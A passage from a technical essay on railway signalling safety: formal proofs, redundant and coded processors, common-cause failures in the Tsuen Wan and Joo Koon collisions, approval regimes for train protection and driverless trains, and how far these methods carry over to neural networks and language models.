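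At each stage the B tool generates lemmas, small statements that the developers have to prove. Some lemmas state that a model respects its own invariants. Others state that a refinement never contradicts the version it came from, which here means that the loop finds the nearest obstacle. The final refinement is detailed enough to translate directly into ordinary code. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, explains that if a qualified translator does this automatically, the proofs replace unit testing.

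*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) reports that developers wrote 115,000 lines of B for the line, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. The tool generated 27,800 lemmas and proved 92% of them automatically. People had to guide it through the other 2,254. Testers later found no bugs in the proved software, and none appeared in early service. Lecomte reports that the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, with no bugs detected.

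Both accounts come from companies with something to sell. Behm and colleagues worked for Matra Transport, which supplied the system, and Lecomte works for ClearSy, which makes the B tool. But a metro operator would probably notice if its safety software needed a new version, so the claim is fairly credible.

The service record is not enough without the proofs. If 20 trains had run day and night from 1998 to 2007, they would have logged about 1.6 million hours. By the formula for failure-free testing, that supports a claim of at most about two dangerous failures per million hours, roughly 2,000 times the rate set by the strictest European target. The proofs support a stronger claim about faults in the code, but they assume the processor runs it correctly, so Matra protected against hardware faults separately.

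### What a proof leaves open

Nobody has proved that trains will not collide, and Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to verify this in the strictest sense, because drivers misjudge their braking, trains brake differently, and some movements, such as two trains sharing a platform, depend on staff following procedures. SafeCap instead checks that an interlocking complies with signalling principles. The grounds for trusting those principles are expert review and what SafeCap's developers count as more than two centuries of railway experience. If a principle is wrong, an interlocking that complies with it will be wrong too.

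Someone also has to translate each principle into an invariant, and forgetting one produces no error message. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safety Invariant Engineering for Interlocking Verification* that the checking is only as thorough and accurate as the invariants.

The proof for the small junction assumes that drivers obey signals, because the junction's table allows a train to enter J only when a route is locked. Suppose a driver runs past a red signal and stops on the points. J is now occupied with no route locked. If the signaller requests a route that needs the points the other way, the interlocking will move them under the train. The assumption about drivers was false, even though the proof's reasoning contains no mistake. Engineers can remove this particular danger by also requiring J to be empty before a route is locked.

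SafeCap's results also assume that installers put the signals where the scheme plan shows them and connected the interlocking's wires to the right devices. Site data can also contain errors that an interlocking check would never reveal. In 2019, a French high-speed train supervised by the European Train Control System ran at 165 km/h through a turnout limited to 100 km/h at La Milesse. Lecomte and Germain report that the French accident investigators responded by recommending the use of testing and formal proof when evaluating how suppliers validate the system's data.

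Sensors raise a similar problem. ClearSy used B for a controller that opens the platform doors on a Paris metro line once it detects a train. The model generated about 1,000 lemmas, and the developers took two days to prove those that the tool could not. But the model assumed that the sensors worked normally, so the railway also needed evidence about sensor errors. A separate team estimated how often outside disturbances would cause wrong readings, and an eight-month trial with about 96,000 trains confirmed the estimates.

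A proof can also leave out the boundaries between systems. A large station may need several Solid State Interlockings, which have to exchange messages when a route crosses from one area to another. Morley modelled these messages and found "moderately serious design flaws" that checking each interlocking's data separately could have missed. He also proved that a small change to the design would remove them.

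Finally, the proof tool could itself contain a bug. In *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues point out that tools usually support a reported violation with an example that an engineer can check, but often provide no evidence when they find no violation. They propose that tools should also produce a certificate that a much simpler, separately verified program can check. In *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking*, Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky (2025) use another proof program, Coq, to justify how SafeCap arrives at the statements it has to prove.

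### Proofs about learned agents

Suppose a developer replaces the two locking rules at the junction with a trained neural network. Its inputs are the state of the routes, the points and J, and its output is a command to lock the main route, lock the branch or wait. The invariants still apply, and an engineer can check them by testing the network on all 16 states, without understanding how it works.

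That is impossible with 2^2000 states, and SafeCap's shortcut does not work for a neural network. Each of SafeCap's half-million proofs is small because each rule in the site data involves only a small part of the station. A neural network has no separate rules to prove one at a time, so every proof about its next action has to cover the whole calculation, including all the parameters. On a grid, the proof would also have to include the equations for how power flows after the action.

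Researchers can prove that small neural networks obey specified rules. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 internal units of a common type, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any given combination of units outputting zero, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic. There are in principle 2^300 combinations, but their program can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

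The team proved, for example, that most of the networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was a certain distance directly ahead and approaching. Some other checks timed out. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they are mostly used to show that small changes to a particular image will not change how a network classifies it. Large language models have billions of parameters, and it is much harder to specify what counts as a correct answer for them.

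These proofs also concern single decisions, while a controller has to remain safe over a long series of them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a trained policy with a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each outcome. A program called Storm can then calculate, for example, how likely the policy is to ever reach a dangerous state. The paper demonstrates this on several benchmark problems. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2022) develops related techniques for uncertain surroundings.

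Such a result can be a real proof, but only about the modelled surroundings and the policy as trained. The developers would have to repeat the calculation after any retraining. The calculation also becomes harder as the policy can reach more states, a problem that induction over readable rules avoids.

In *Validation of Reinforcement Learning Agents and Safety Shields with ProB* (2024), Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel connected a learned agent driving on a simulated highway to ProB, a tool that runs and checks models written in B. They replayed the agent's runs and estimated how often it behaved safely, which is useful testing but not a proof. They also surrounded the agent with readable rules that block unsafe actions as it runs, and rules of that kind are much easier to prove correct.

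### Language models that write the rules

Proof is much more useful when a learned system writes rules than when it controls trains. If a language model drafts the site data for a station, the result is as readable as an engineer's work, and SafeCap could check it the same way, however the model produced it. The proof would still have its usual gaps, so a draft that followed every formal principle could still be based on the wrong scheme plan.

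Lecomte and Germain, who also work at CLEARSY, have tried the riskier approach of using Anthropic's language model Claude to draft the checks. The checks cover trackside data for the European Train Control System, such as speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, which are devices on the track that send information to passing trains. Claude helped to extract 147 rules from the official specifications and to write some of them in the mathematical language of B. An established program, the CLEARSY Data Solver, then tests the data against the rules.

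One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the limit in the rule has to be 500. Some early drafts of distance rules used unscaled numbers. A limit of 5 would have required a gap of only 5 centimetres, and almost any layout would have passed.

Only 43 of the 147 rules can be checked from the track model alone. The others depend on details such as exactly how messages are coded or how equipment on the train behaves. The team had written 22 of the 43, plus 60 more based on engineering practice and internal consistency.

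In a first test, the team applied 42 rules to data containing deliberate errors. The data violated seven rules, all because of the planted errors, and satisfied 28. The other seven had nothing to check, for instance because the data included no loops. The solver reports these rules separately, so nobody mistakes an unused rule for a successful check. The team had also applied three rules to one of the simulator's regular databases and found no violations.

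Claude's mistakes included confusing a position along one stretch of track with a position in the whole network. The main example of a caught error is a file describing a simulated railway. The file looked correct, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked the fingerprints used to identify the simulator's files. The rejection is therefore weak evidence that the software would catch a plausible but dangerous speed limit.

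The solver can find data that break a rule, but it cannot check whether the rule matches the specification. CLEARSY therefore requires an engineer to review everything the model writes, as it already did for rules written by people. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers accepted, corrected or rejected.

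## Redundant computers and shared faults

Even a program that has been proved correct can give a wrong result if its processor fails or electrical interference changes a number in memory. By the 1980s railway engineers had two main defences: they could run the program on several processors and compare the results, or run it on one processor and attach check codes to the numbers. Signalling engineers still disagreed about the choice in 1986, when Shook's *Microprocessors in Fail-Safe Systems* defended the single processor and noted that the firms preferring several were mainly European. Both designs work well against hardware faults, but neither detects a mistake in the program itself.

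### Two out of three

Solid State Interlocking, the British system whose site data SafeCap checks, first controlled conventional signals at Leamington Spa on 8 September 1985. Its three processors run the same program on the same inputs, and the system acts on a result only if at least two of them agree. If a faulty processor calculates that an occupied route is free, the other two outvote it.

Two processors would be enough for safety, because the system could stop the trains whenever they disagreed. The third keeps the railway running after a failure, because the system can carry on with the other two. According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025), 600 of these interlockings are still in service around the world, and the equipment averages about ten years between failures, compared with the two and a half its designers had calculated.

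### One processor with coded numbers

The French vital coded processor runs a single program on a single processor and encodes every number so that errors can be detected. In the simplest version, the software multiplies each value by a fixed number. If that number is 97, then 5 becomes 485 and 7 becomes 679. Their sum is 1,164, which is still a multiple of 97 (97 × 12). If a fault changes it to 1,165, the check fails. A random error would pass this check about once in 97 times. Real systems use much longer codes, and 40 extra bits reduce the chance to about one in a trillion.

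This check would miss the error if the processor fetched the wrong number from memory, because every stored number is a multiple of 97. Each variable therefore also has a time stamp that changes every cycle and its own signature, a fixed amount added to the coded value. Engineers work out in advance the signature each calculation should produce. If the processor uses the wrong variable, skips a step or picks up an old value, the signature comes out wrong and the equipment goes to its safe state.

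Dollé's *Vital Software* explains that the codes also reveal errors introduced by the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. Dollé's employer, Siemens, combined the coded processor with the B method. The codes complement proofs like those for Météor, which cover the program but not its execution.

But if a programmer forgets to make the program check whether the main route is locked before locking the branch route, all three processors would give the same command to lock both. A coded processor would also lock both, and its codes would all be correct, because they only confirm that it followed its instructions.

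### Why shared faults dominate

Suppose each of three computers gives a wrong result on one demand in a thousand, so p = 0.001. (A demand is an occasion when the system has to respond correctly.) If the computers fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 0.000003

If each of three computers has a 0.001 probability of failing independently, the probability that two fail together is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than the probability that a single computer fails. Suppose, however, that 5% of each computer's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a programming mistake or an overheated equipment room. These shared failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, which makes them about 17 times as likely as independent double failures.

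| Arrangement | Failures per million demands, all independent | Failures per million demands, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 53 |
| Majority of five | 0.01 | 50 |

Adding two more computers makes almost no difference once some failures are shared. In this example, independent faults would be the bigger problem only if shared causes accounted for less than about 0.3% of each computer's failures. A mistake in a program that all three computers run affects all of them, so voting does not protect against it.

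The calculation also understates the danger of shared faults relative to independent ones. Two processors with unrelated hardware faults will rarely produce the same wrong command, so the voter usually finds no majority and stops the trains. But a programming mistake makes all the processors issue the same wrong command, so the voter accepts it.

### The Tsuen Wan collision

In March 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong while the operator, MTR, was testing new signalling on the Tsuen Wan metro line at night. The cause was an error in a backup computer that its designers had deliberately kept partly separate from the main ones. Each section of the line had a main computer, a "hot standby" that kept in step with it, and a "warm standby" to take over if both failed. Only one of the three was in control at any time, so they did not vote. MTR had asked for this unusual arrangement to meet its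 strict targets for keeping the service running.

The main computer sent data to the warm standby every 100 milliseconds. The designers left out six kinds of data to reduce the risk that bad data that disabled the first two computers would also disable the standby. These included the "conflict zones", places such as crossovers where the system must keep two trains from meeting. When it took over, the warm standby was supposed to rebuild the missing information from trackside readings and its own database. But a software change in July 2017 introduced a programming error, and the routine that should have combined the two sources never ran.

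At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March, MTR was running 34 trains on the line to rehearse a failure of two of the three computers. The third, a warm standby, was in control but had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station. A train entering the station at 19 km/h hit one that was leaving at 31 km/h. One driver pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

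The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traces the missed error to the design documents. These documents listed some of the data that the warm standby would not receive but left out the conflict zones, so later checks had no written requirement to test against. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, had not fully assessed the risks of adding a third computer. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests fully simulated conflicting routes after a double failure. When investigators later ran the same software in simulators, the simulated trains also collided, so such a test could have exposed the problem.

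MTR's independent safety assessor raised concerns in October 2018. In February 2019 it told MTR that the likelihood of unsafe incidents was unacceptably high, and it repeated its concerns on 5 March. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor was responsible for judging whether the system was safe for passengers, not whether it was ready for tests with trains. The contractor had mostly finished additional software checks by 1 March, but these also missed the error. EMSD concluded that MTR should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor.

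The separation protected the warm standby against copied data, but it required new code that ran only after two other computers had failed. Normal operation therefore provided no evidence about that code. The eight earlier drills went smoothly, but they provided no evidence about it either, because they rehearsed other kinds of problems.

### Different programmers, same mistakes

Because identical programs share every mistake, a railway could commission different ones. Swedish State Railways did this for points and signals around Gothenburg. Two separately written programs made each calculation, and the signals went to red if the two results differed. Such a system fails dangerously only when both programs make the same mistake, so its value depends on how often that happens.

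Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases, and Knight and Leveson compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

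Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while about 126 would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, since the specification was clear on both points. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes, which weakens the objection that the programmers were students.

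Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many shared failures. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at failure rates as low as the strictest targets.

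Knight and Leveson concluded that diverse programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected by chance. Many of the agents had drawn the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

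Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting was good at cancelling out one unusually bad program, but it could not correct a mistake that two programs in the group shared.

### Copies of a model and models from different companies

The same problem affects learned agents that make the decisions themselves. Three copies of a reinforcement-learning policy have the same parameters, so they will normally choose the same action from the same inputs, even when it is wrong. Voting among them protects only against hardware faults. Copies of a language model may give different answers because the software usually selects words partly at random. Voting can remove some of the resulting errors, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

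Separately trained models have different parameters, but their developers often use similar data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the models have in common.

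A majority vote among models can easily be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from the other. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore worth about 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only about 2.6. The answers counted as correct were the majority opinions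 of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That objection does not apply to mathematics, where Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, found that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 5.2% of problems. The correlations between pairs of models had suggested about 2%. An assessor would therefore need to count how often all the models fail together, since pairwise figures can make the group look safer than it is.

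Mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of five programs from mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. But failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and an independent check matters most to a safety system in rare conditions.

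Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families reduced their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues use a formula that explains why. If two models each have an error rate of p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

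p² + ρp(1 − p)

Models that make many errors will often be wrong together by coincidence, because p² is large. For a reliable controller, the correlation matters far more. With p = 0.001, two independent agents would both be wrong once in a million demands. With a correlation of 0.26, they would both be wrong about 261 times in a million, so the pair would be only about four times better than one agent. The 0.26 figure may not apply to railway or grid decisions, because these experiments used claims, exam questions and short programs. A developer would have to measure the correlation on the control task itself, using a test that includes many rare conditions.

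Voting also suits an interlocking better than a grid. Whether a route is safe has one correct answer, and an interlocking can refuse the route if its processors disagree. On a grid, one agent might propose relieving an overloaded line by opening a circuit breaker, and another by reducing a generator's output. Both plans could work, so the disagreement would not reveal a fault, and switching between the agents could leave each plan half finished. Operators might learn more from a separate checker of a different design, which can test whether a proposed action keeps the grid within its limits without having to choose the same action itself.

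## Approving train protection and driverless trains

Train protection is a separate checker of this kind. A person or another program drives the train, and the protection system intervenes only when the train is about to exceed its limits.

### How a braking curve works

The on-board computer of the European Train Control System works backwards from the place where the train must stop. A train moving at speed v and braking at a steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Each point on the approach therefore has a maximum speed from which the emergency brake can still stop the train in time. These speeds form the braking curve, and its shape depends on the slope of the track and how well the train brakes.

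The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives the example of a train going down a 1-in-100 slope at 300 km/h. The display signals the driver to brake 7,513 metres before the stopping point. The driver has nine seconds (750 metres) to respond, and the computer intervenes four seconds (333 metres) after that. The emergency brake then takes 2.5 seconds (208 metres) to build up. The remaining 6.2 kilometres cover the braking itself and allowances for the slope, errors in the measured speed, and weak brakes.

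To allow for weak brakes, the computer counts on only a little over 70% of the train's nominal braking. One factor, about 0.8, covers variation between brakes on dry rails. The company that manages the track decides how cautious this factor must be, and in the example the brakes would fall short of it once in a billion emergency stops. Another factor, 0.893, allows for wet rails. The equipment's hourly hazard target is separate and covers only failures to command the brakes.

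The computer can allow a shorter braking distance when it has better information about a train's brakes. If a train always has the same coaches, engineers can store its braking figures on board. Otherwise, someone enters a single braking percentage before departure, and the computer estimates the figures from it. For the same three-coach train travelling at 160 km/h, the calculated braking distance is 2,107 metres with stored figures and 2,464 metres with estimated ones.

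Train protection enforces only the limits that reach the computer, and in Wales in 2017 some temporary speed restrictions did not reach it. It also cannot detect a tree across the line. With correct data, it would stop a badly trained artificial driver from running past the end of its permitted track, but the driver would have to detect the tree and respond to it.

### Grades of automation

Railways grade automation by how much of the driver's work the equipment takes over:

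| Grade | Who controls speed | Who watches the track | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, under train protection | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Software, between stations | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Software | Nobody, or sensors | Attendant |
| 4 | Software | Nobody, or sensors | None needed |

The biggest step is from grade 2 to grade 3, because nobody at the front is watching the track any more. Metros mostly avoid the problem by using tunnels, fences and platform doors to keep people off the track.

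Météor, the driverless Paris line, was designed to carry trains with drivers as well. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, explain that its computers send each automatic train a point it must not pass. Signals direct the manually driven trains, and a driver can disobey them, so the anti-collision software had to handle both kinds of train. A team at RATP, the operator, modelled each safety function separately and tested the finished software by different methods rather than relying on the supplier's validation.

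### Positive Train Control, gate by gate

In 2008, the US Congress ordered railroads to install Positive Train Control, the American form of train protection, on many main lines. The last deadline was the end of 2020, when the mandate covered 41 railroads (Federal Railroad Administration, 2021). Federal rules (eCFR) require the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, unauthorized entry into work zones, and movements over wrongly set points.

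A railroad with a new system goes through these steps:

| Step | What the railroad provides | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | The lines to equip, and their order | Approves or rejects it within 90 days |
| Development plan | The design, the type of traffic, safety targets, backup methods and critical assumptions | Grants a Type Approval, if possible within 60 days |
| Field testing | Test procedures, places, dates and protection for other trains | Can add conditions |
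| Safety plan | A hazard log, a risk assessment of the system as built, test results, and plans for training and monitoring | Certifies the system, if possible within 180 days |

The railroad cannot put the system into service before certification. In the safety plan, it has to document every difference from the development plan or attest that there are none. The agency can also require an independent assessment. The railroad hires and pays the assessor, who must have no ties to the supplier.

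After certification, the railroad must notify the agency within 15 days if a known hazard occurs more often than the hazard log allows, or if a hazard that nobody identified occurs even once. If experience in service undermines an assumption behind the approval, the agency can reopen the approval, add conditions or revoke it. This process would suit learned systems well, because their developers are likely to discover some hazards only in service.

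The burden of proof depends on the type of system. A "non-vital overlay" is added to an existing method of running trains and does not have to follow the strictest design principles. The railroad must show that it removes at least 80% of the risk of the accidents that Positive Train Control is meant to prevent. The test is harder for a system that replaces the existing method, because the railroad must establish "with a high degree of confidence" that the system adds no unmitigated hazards.

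A developer seeking approval for a learned system as an overlay could use statistics to support a claim of 80%, but the rules for risk assessment also require evidence that the developers have found and corrected all software defects. A trained network's wrong answer does not correspond to a faulty line of code that someone can fix, and retraining may correct that answer but make others wrong.

If the system drives the train fully automatically, both plans must list every hazard that the driver must still handle. The driver must also keep practising, for instance by driving manually for a four-hour shift or for four hours in a simulator. For a driverless train, that list would be a useful first draft of what whatever replaces the driver has to do.

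European approval is more divided, because the train and the trackside equipment need separate authorisations and different companies are responsible for them. This division lets a train run on several countries' networks, but safety then depends on data, such as braking figures, passed between different companies' equipment. An independent assessor examines every significant change, whereas the American agency decides case by case whether to require an independent assessment.

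### Driverless ore trains in Western Australia

Australia's rail safety regulator approved driverless trains on Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in the Pilbara region in 2018. Rio Tinto (2018) announced the decision on 18 May and planned to introduce the trains in phases, finishing by the end of the year. The regulator granted an accreditation, which permits a company to run a particular kind of railway. This is more like approving an organisation, as is done on the grid, than approving a signalling product.

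Rail UK reported that trains began running in autonomous mode in early 2017, well before the approval, with a driver on board to monitor them, and that the company completed a pilot on a 100 km route at the end of that year. *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* (iTnews) reported that by the time of the approval, the software was driving about 65% of all train kilometres on the network, with drivers still there to intervene in an emergency. *Autonomous trains get regulator's go-ahead in Australia* (TechCentral.ie, 2018) put the total so far at more than 3 million kilometres.

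Suppose none of those kilometres ended in a serious accident. By the formula for failure-free testing, this would support a claim of at most one serious accident per million kilometres, with 95% confidence. But the claim would be about the software and the driver together. To judge the software alone, the company would have to record every time the driver intervened and work out what would have happened otherwise.

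Approval was also easier because these trains carry ore between the company's own mines and ports, with no passengers aboard. The same record would be much weaker evidence for a commuter line, where people crowd the platforms and trespassers are more common.

### The Joo Koon collision

On 15 November 2017, one train ran into another at Joo Koon station in Singapore, injuring 37 people. The East-West Line was changing signalling systems. The new system controlled only an extension at the western end, and the old one controlled the rest.

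The new system puts a protective "bubble" around each train to keep others at a safe distance. The Straits Times (2017) reported that a trackside device at Clementi removed the bubble from one train. This had no effect at first, because the old signalling did not use bubbles, and the train ran safely to the eastern end of the line and back. The problem became apparent after the train switched to the new system at Pioneer station, and the driver continued in manual mode.

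According to preliminary findings reported in the Malay Mail (2017), the new system then registered this six-car train as having three cars. A second train, in automatic mode with 517 passengers on board, stopped 36 metres behind it, then moved forward and hit it.

In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2018) blamed the collision on software that could not handle a particular combination of failures, which arose because two signalling systems were running on one line. In *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents*, the Land Transport Authority cleared the operator, SMRT, of causing the collision.

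The second train had a member of staff in the cab and an emergency stop button. But the train's logs showed there was not enough time to apply the brakes, according to *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*. A person who supervises automation that nearly always works may get only a few seconds' warning when it fails.

Thales, the supplier, corrected the software and agreed to set up a simulator in Singapore that could reproduce local conditions. The authorities also separated the extension from the rest of the line until the whole line had changed over to the new system. Introducing the new system in stages created situations that would not have arisen with either system alone, although it should have limited the risk. A railway that plans a staged introduction therefore needs a safety argument for each intermediate arrangement as well as for the finished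 one.

### Trains that have to see

Engineers had written all the rules at Joo Koon and still missed a combination of two signalling systems. A train that relies on cameras has to cope with many more combinations, of weather, light, scenery and objects. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

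Distance is part of the difficulty, because the three-coach train in the braking example needs more than 900 metres to stop from 160 km/h, even at nominal braking performance. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a detector trained on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images. The detector found nothing valid in photographs, taken from 400 metres away, of green signals on British main lines, which a driver at 125 mph should be able to see from that distance. This was a minimal check, and the training images were meant mainly for finding tracks and obstacles. The result shows that this training set did not suit the task, but it does not show that cameras cannot read distant signals.

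Developers limit the task by stating an operating domain, the conditions under which they have shown that the system works. A driverless regional train's domain might be one named line, speeds up to 100 km/h, and no falling snow. Software can then compare incoming images with the domain and the training data and raise an alarm when the images no longer match. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider this detection feasible, but responding to an alarm is harder. If the model needs retraining, the developers also have to revise the domain and validate the system again, which is slow and expensive.

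The number of possible combinations also grows quickly as the list of conditions gets longer. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness or leaves on the line, produce 1,024 combinations. And a model may react to something that nobody thought to list, such as low sun on wet rails.

### The safe.trAIn safety argument

The German project safe.trAIn aimed to build a safety case for a driverless regional train that runs on an open railway and uses AI to detect obstacles. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), one of the project's papers, acknowledges that this problem has no general solution yet. It proposes a process in which developers keep verifying and reassessing the model as they change it.

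*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies a method for building the argument to one component, a track detector, which labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Developers start with a list of known AI weaknesses and decide which ones matter for the detector. They turn each relevant weakness into a goal, break the goal into checkable requirements, and collect evidence for each requirement. If the concern is poor training data, for example, one requirement might set a minimum number of images taken in tunnels.

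An assessor can examine an argument like this piece by piece, which is an improvement on a single accuracy figure. But the argument supports safety only to the extent that its list of weaknesses is complete. The case study also covers only one of the train's many AI components, so it is not a safety case for the whole train.

Another proposal is to combine several detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) calculates the risk for driverless freight trains with redundant detection channels. As with redundant computers, the benefit depends on the channels failing independently. Fog would impair two cameras at the same time, whereas a camera and a radar are more likely to fail independently.

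### SACRED and the people who run trains

Like the French authority, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, object to average accuracy because it can hide a detector's almost total failure in a rare class of situations. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying on the track, a detector that misses every such person but makes no other errors would still be 99.99% accurate.

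Their seven-step method, SACRED, produces an initial safety case and identifies what to measure. A proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin prompted the work. They start from the hazards that any system would meet in a particular place, rather than the conditions that a particular system can handle, and call this an operational domain model. It suits railways because a line's layout rarely changes, and drivers also have to learn each route before driving it.

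H and colleagues tested the value of such context by predicting the next power or brake setting in 25 simulated train runs into Newcastle. One model gave speed, signals and other data the same weight throughout the journey, while another used weights that a railway professional had set for each phase. When the train was cruising, the phase-specific weights raised accuracy from between 65% and 75% to about 80%, and to about 90% when the model also knew the previous settings. The team tuned the weights for the best results on this route, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They also had trouble reproducing the method outside the simulator.

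Hunter, McDermid and Burton interviewed eight people for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) to find out how railway staff think about safety. The interviewees, recruited through the British train drivers' union ASLEF, included current and former drivers, route designers and union safety staff. The researchers spoke to each person by video for 45 to 75 minutes and ended by asking them to define railway safety in a phrase.

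The interviewees thought that driving a train was fundamentally different from driving a car, since a train driver has to know about signals, crossings and station speeds kilometres ahead. They liked technology that helps drivers read signals, but had little interest in removing drivers. Drivers tended to see the railway as already safe as long as they did their own job properly, and designers saw safety as following the rules. The designers said they would assure a new line using guidelines from earlier routes, updated after incidents. The first learned agent to drive a train would have no such history.

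The interviews with eight people from a drivers' union are more useful as a source of hazards that engineers might overlook than as evidence of the industry's view of driverless trains. One interviewee pointed out that closing a railway also carries a risk, because some passengers will drive instead. An obstacle detector that keeps stopping trains for plastic bags could therefore make travel more dangerous overall.

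### As safe as a driver

Regulators could ask a learned driver to be at least as safe as a human one, but they have good figures for only part of what drivers do. Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate by Chris Harrison and others that passenger train drivers pass a stop signal about once in 43,000 approaches. To show with 95% confidence that a learned signal reader does no worse, a company would need about 129,000 approaches without an error. A fleet of 100 trains, each meeting ten stop signals a day, would make that many approaches in a little over four months.

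Nobody has a comparable figure for how often drivers notice obstacles in time. Railways record the people and objects that trains hit, but a driver who brakes early and avoids a collision may leave no record. Many collisions are also unavoidable because trains take a long time to stop, so the number of collisions is a poor measure of how well drivers spot obstacles. Researchers could test drivers and detectors on the same staged obstacles, placed at distances where braking would still help. Even then, the comparison would leave out drivers' other work, such as noticing a damaged embankment or arranging with a signaller what to do about it.

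### Which steps carry over

Running a learned system in parallel, without giving it control, carries over well for perception. While a driver drives, the system watches the line and records what it would have done, and the company examines every disagreement. This works for signals because the interlocking's records show what each signal displayed. It is weaker for obstacles because a person whom both the driver and the system missed may go unnoticed. An agent that controls a grid is even harder to test this way because the grid would not respond to its proposals, which is also a limitation of testing on recorded data.

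Staged entry to service also carries over to learned agents, provided that each stage includes the conditions that make the next one dangerous. Good results in summer do not justify running trains in snow, and planners must already know that snow matters to include a winter stage. Retraining the model between stages weakens the evidence from earlier stages.

A stated operating domain depends most on knowing which conditions matter, because people define its boundaries in their own terms and the model's weaknesses may not match them. On a railway, knowledge of the route helps, and a train that leaves its domain can usually slow down or stop. A storm can push a grid outside an agent's domain just when operators are busiest, and someone must then take over from the agent without interrupting the power supply.

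## Checking power dispatch software

Because no outside body certifies dispatch software in North America, grid operators have to test it themselves.

### One dispatch cycle

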